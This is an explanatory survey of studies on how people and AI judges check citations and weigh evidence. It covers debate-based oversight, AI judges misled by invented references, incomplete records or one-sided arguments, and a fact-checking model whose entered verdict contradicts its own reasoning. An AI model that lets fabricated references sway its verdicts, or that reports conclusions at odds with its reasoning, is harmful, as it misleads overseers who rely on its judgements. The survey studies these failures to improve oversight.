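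Participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or about 10 per cent. Checking meant only resting the mouse on a citation to see its web address. People gave lower ratings to the answers they checked, but checking may not be the cause, since they probably checked answers they already doubted. Checked answers with random citations scored 7.55 on average, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference that could easily be chance. Seeing the web addresses may have removed people's unwarranted trust in the random citations.

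Having citations is a weak sign that an answer is right. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports no significant link between how often six chatbots cited sources and how often they answered correctly. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8 per cent of its answers and got 85.0 per cent right, while Gemini 3 Pro cited them in 84.7 per cent and got 93.7 per cent right. (Six chatbots are too few to rule out a moderate link.)

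In a larger experiment, Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 people one chatbot answer about gardening, arithmetic or medicine. Some answers had source labels, some stated the AI's confidence, and some had neither. The labels slightly changed people's first impressions, but this effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. That is reassuring only when someone reveals the right answer, whereas the manager of the water utility has to act on a first impression or do some checking.

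### Explanations compared with evidence

Si and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to decide whether claims were true. Some read ChatGPT's explanation of why a claim was true or false, and others read passages retrieved by a search program. The two groups were about equally accurate, and the people reading explanations were faster. But when an explanation was wrong, people tended to follow it. Showing people ChatGPT's arguments both for and against the claim reduced this problem, but did not make them significantly more accurate than the passages did. Giving people both an explanation and the passages was no better than giving them the passages alone.

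Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* offers a reason for results like these. It argues that an explanation improves a person's decision only if it makes the AI's answer easier to verify. A route drawn through a maze does this, because anyone can follow the line and see whether it hits a wall. A fluent paragraph about mineral deposits doesn't make an answer easier for an accountant to verify. An exact quotation from the regulator's guidance helps a person verify what the regulator wrote, but not whether the advice suits this town's pipes.

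Later experiments mostly fit the argument. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a controlled experiment, *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*. In it, explanations made people rely more on the AI whether it was right or wrong, but people relied less on its wrong answers when it cited sources. Warren and colleagues also mention evidence that people who checked the sources were better at telling when to rely on the AI, though they still relied on it too much.

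*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) gives the clearest evidence that checkable links help people judge both correct and incorrect claims. In its experiments, a chatbot analysed records of events in order, such as a patient's hospital visits. A citation beside each claim opened a window showing the steps of the analysis and their results. People given these citations tended to rate correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, than people given no explanation did. The citations were also better than program code at exposing incorrect claims, presumably because the steps were easier to read. The experiments measured ratings, not decisions with consequences, but they suggest that a readable log entry for the corrosion model would help the manager more than the model's code would.

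### When research confirms a wrong answer

Opening a source takes much less work than finding out independently whether an answer is right. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested the larger task with 106 British freelancers. Each answered 48 two-choice questions on surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question and knew that it was usually but not always right. They then researched each question online for about 20 minutes without AI. Half of them also had a list of points to research, written by GPT-4.

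GPT-4 was right 75 per cent of the time. Participants were right 74 per cent of the time without the list and 73 per cent with it, so they would have done as well by accepting every GPT-4 answer. Each participant spent about 16 hours on the research.

After doing the research, the participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose more when it was right. They often explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer. Recchia and colleagues attributed this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes.

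Some of the increase may have been reasonable. Suppose a non-expert finds a contradiction for 30 per cent of wrong answers and mistakenly finds one for 5 per cent of right answers. Finding no contradiction is then about 1.36 times as likely for a right answer as for a wrong one (0.95/0.70), which should raise confidence from 75 per cent to 80 per cent. Raising it much further would be a mistake, because the search would probably have missed a problem even if there was one.

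GPT-4 wrote the lists of points to research as well as the answers, which may have made the lists less useful. For the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged only 39 per cent of the points on its lists likely to steer a non-expert towards the right answer. This supports the view that choosing what to check takes some knowledge of the subject. It is weaker evidence about checking citations, because the participants were not opening sources that GPT-4 had given them.

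### Debates with verified quotations

In AI safety research, *debate* is a method in which two debaters argue for opposite answers and a judge who knows less than they do chooses an answer. Two early experiments used questions about long stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote from the story, and software marked a quotation as verified if its words matched the text.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023), human judges chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time after a debate between humans and 74 per cent of the time after *consultancy*. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer and is assigned the wrong one half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) used language models as the debaters. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time and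 AI judges 76 per cent, compared with 60 and 48 per cent for judges who saw neither the story they were asked about nor any arguments.

Later results have been less encouraging. Before their main study, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people discuss hard questions with GPT-3.5, an older model. The model alone was right 75 per cent of the time, and people who talked to it were right 69 per cent. People who also read a short argument for each answer reached 73 per cent, not significantly different from the model alone. Recchia and colleagues add that advisers in the earlier debate studies argued for the wrong answer half the time, whereas a real AI is usually trying to give the right one. They knew of no public test with human judges in which an oversight method had done better than asking a leading model for its answer.

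*Beyond Risk Cues* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses debate to decide whether a YouTube video promotes a scam. One AI debater argues that it does and another that it does not. A program marks a quotation as verified if it appears word for word in the video's title, description or transcript, and marks a reference to a still image as verified if that image exists. An AI judge then reads the debate and looks at the video's text and images.

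One such judge, a small model trained on these debates, judged 93.4 per cent of 1,324 test videos correctly when it read a debate and 93.3 per cent when it didn't. The debates reduced its false alarms on harmless videos with suspicious features from about 33 to 24. But since overall accuracy hardly changed, it must have made nearly as many new mistakes on other videos.

In one example, a video offered viewers a chance to win a gift card if they subscribed and left a comment. The prosecution quoted the offer as evidence of a scam, and the defence quoted the same words as evidence of an ordinary promotion. All 13 citations in the debate passed the check, so the verification marks could not help the judge to choose. (The judge correctly decided that it was a promotion.)

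Wang and colleagues also gave judges arguments that used only genuine evidence to support the wrong verdict. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 each changed their verdicts on fewer than 1 per cent of the videos they had first judged correctly. GLM-4.1V, a much smaller model without special training, changed its verdict on 57.6 per cent. Adding the opposing argument and both rebuttals reduced this to 10.5 per cent. Seeing the other side can therefore protect a weak judge from selective arguments that checking the quotations would not catch.

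None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the verified quotation. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the advisers could quote the story too, so the gap between 84 and 74 per cent reflects the addition of a second debater. In the study by Khan and colleagues, the judges with the lowest scores saw neither arguments nor quotations. Wang and colleagues tried removing the debate and the training, but did not test keeping the debate while hiding the marks. A clean test would give two groups of judges the same debates, including some with invented quotations, and show the marks to only one group.

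### AI judges with invented references or incomplete records

An AI judge can read every source it receives, so the low click rates may not apply to it. But a judge that cannot look anything up may treat a reference as a sign of quality. In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), Chen and colleagues added invented references to the weaker of two answers, and some AI judges switched to preferring it. In *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), Ye and colleagues also found that made-up citations could change AI judges' verdicts, and that some judges were more easily swayed than others. Both studies used models that are now old. An overseer can avoid most of the problem by checking that each reference exists and removing any that don't before the judge sees the answer.

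A record meant to help the judge can also do harm. An AI may accurately quote a real document that a newer one has replaced. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether AI judges notice this, using 48 technical standards for the internet that newer standards had replaced. The publisher's index lists every replacement, so the researchers knew the right answers.

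Each judge saw a question about which document specified something on a given date, and an answer that wrongly cited the replaced document. It also saw the titles, dates and summaries of the old and new documents, with any direct mention of the replacement removed. When the judges also had a correct line from the index, they caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors, while a simple lookup would have caught all 48.

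Shah and colleagues then deleted half the replacements from the record, as if the record keeper had missed them. The table shows how many of those 24 errors each judge caught.

| Judge | Texts alone | Record reads "in force" | Record reads "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled as unverified | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
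| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record, even though it saw the same texts. The words "no replacement recorded" were true, but with them the judges still missed errors they had caught without the record. The judges said nothing about most of the errors they missed. Gemini's silence was partly due to the reply form. When the form allowed judges to report a conflict, Gemini did so in 14 of the 24 cases, but the other judges seldom did.

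A warning helped three of the four judges, but it brought back false alarms. When GPT-5.5 saw only the texts, it wrongly flagged 8 of 48 documents that a newer document had updated but not replaced. It flagged none when given the record without the warning, and 8 again when the warning was added. Shah and colleagues think the judges went back to ignoring the record instead of weighing it against the texts.

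Whether a record helps the judge depends on how complete it is. With the record, GPT-5.5 caught every error when the replacement was listed and 9 of 24 when it wasn't. With only the texts, it caught 46 of 48. At those rates, it catches more errors without the record once more than about one in 15 replacements is missing. Claude caught only 37 of 48 from the texts, so the record helps it until more than a third of the replacements are missing. These thresholds come from small samples and don't count false alarms, which would favour the record.

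An overseer can get most of both benefits by separating the tasks. A program can look up each citation in the record, and the AI judge can read the documents without being told the result. The overseer then reviews anything either one flags. In the water report, this would catch a withdrawn edition of the regulator's guidance even if the index had missed it, but it would also raise some false alarms about documents still in force.

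### Judges that list the counterevidence and ignore it

A judge given evidence on both sides may still reach a verdict that doesn't reflect both. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested AI judges on 150 claims that human annotators had labelled as having conflicting evidence. The judges could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. The instructions told them not to force a conflicting case into a yes or no, and gave three examples.

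Four recent models still gave a one-sided verdict on 21 to 48 per cent of these claims. With neutral instructions, the rates rose to between 59 and 64 per cent. One claim was that face masks cause a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted the claim in general but included an exception for patients with lung disease who wore tight-fitting masks for long periods. An earlier panel of three models chose "refutes" with an average confidence of 96 per cent.

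In another version of the test, each judge listed the evidence for and against the claim before giving its verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra gave a one-sided verdict on 27 of the conflicting claims, and in 18 of those cases it had listed evidence for the other side. Claude Sonnet 5 had done so for 23 of its 33 one-sided verdicts. The two openly available models had done so less often, for 27 of 58 and 13 of 37.

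These rates depend on the annotators' labels, which nobody has independently confirmed for this set of claims. A judge may sometimes be right that one side's evidence is much stronger, but the manager should still read the list as well as the verdict. If an AI judge supports the report's advice but lists two towns where the opposite happened, the manager should ask the chemist about those towns.

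A majority vote among several judges can also hide conflicts in the evidence. In the earlier panel, nearly half of the one-sided verdicts came from two judges outvoting a third that had declined to take a side. When Xu let any one judge's report of a conflict decide the result, one-sided verdicts on claims with conflicting evidence fell from 18.7 to 10.0 per cent, but accuracy on claims with clear evidence also fell, from 78 to 67 per cent. An overseer with time to follow up could instead keep the majority verdict and review the cases where a judge disagreed.

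### Separating search errors from judgement errors

When an AI fact-checker gives a wrong verdict, it may have failed to find the evidence or failed to use it. A better search fixes only the first problem. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested the two problems separately with a small model and 293 claims, some written from Wikipedia and others taken from public statements.

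The researchers first made the search easy by giving the system small collections of the evidence that human annotators had used. A single search found the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still labelled 34 claims as lacking evidence when the annotators had judged them supported or refuted, even though it had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The model gave no verdict on 15 of those 33, and the system's safety rules overturned its verdicts on the other 18.

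One claim was that Labor Day, an American holiday, cannot honour workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The system found a sentence saying that it does, and the model correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was false, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage backed this verdict, a safety rule changed it to "not enough information", which was also wrong. Searching again could not have fixed this error, and methods that searched repeatedly used two to nine times as many model calls without a consistent gain.

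The search affected accuracy much more when the system had to use all of Wikipedia or large collections of web pages. Accuracy with a single search fell by 17 to 29 percentage points, and more elaborate searching did not recover the loss. Pavlíček and colleagues used the 293 claims while developing their system, so the exact rates may not carry over to new claims or larger models.

DeVerna and colleagues attribute more of the problem to access to evidence. According to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, they asked 15 models to predict how the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated more than 6,000 political claims. They scored the models with macro F1, which averages performance across the six possible ratings and has a maximum of 1. Supplying relevant summaries of PolitiFact's own articles raised the best system's score from 0.27 to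 0.90. However, a summary of the article about a claim may well reveal its rating, so the result shows that models can use a good answer when given one, but it is a weaker test of how well they weigh raw evidence.

The manager can tell the two kinds of error apart by keeping a copy of what the AI judge read. Suppose the judge rejects citation 17. If the finding about lead is missing from that copy, the manager should get the full article and ask the judge again. If the finding is there, the manager should read the passage and overrule the judge.
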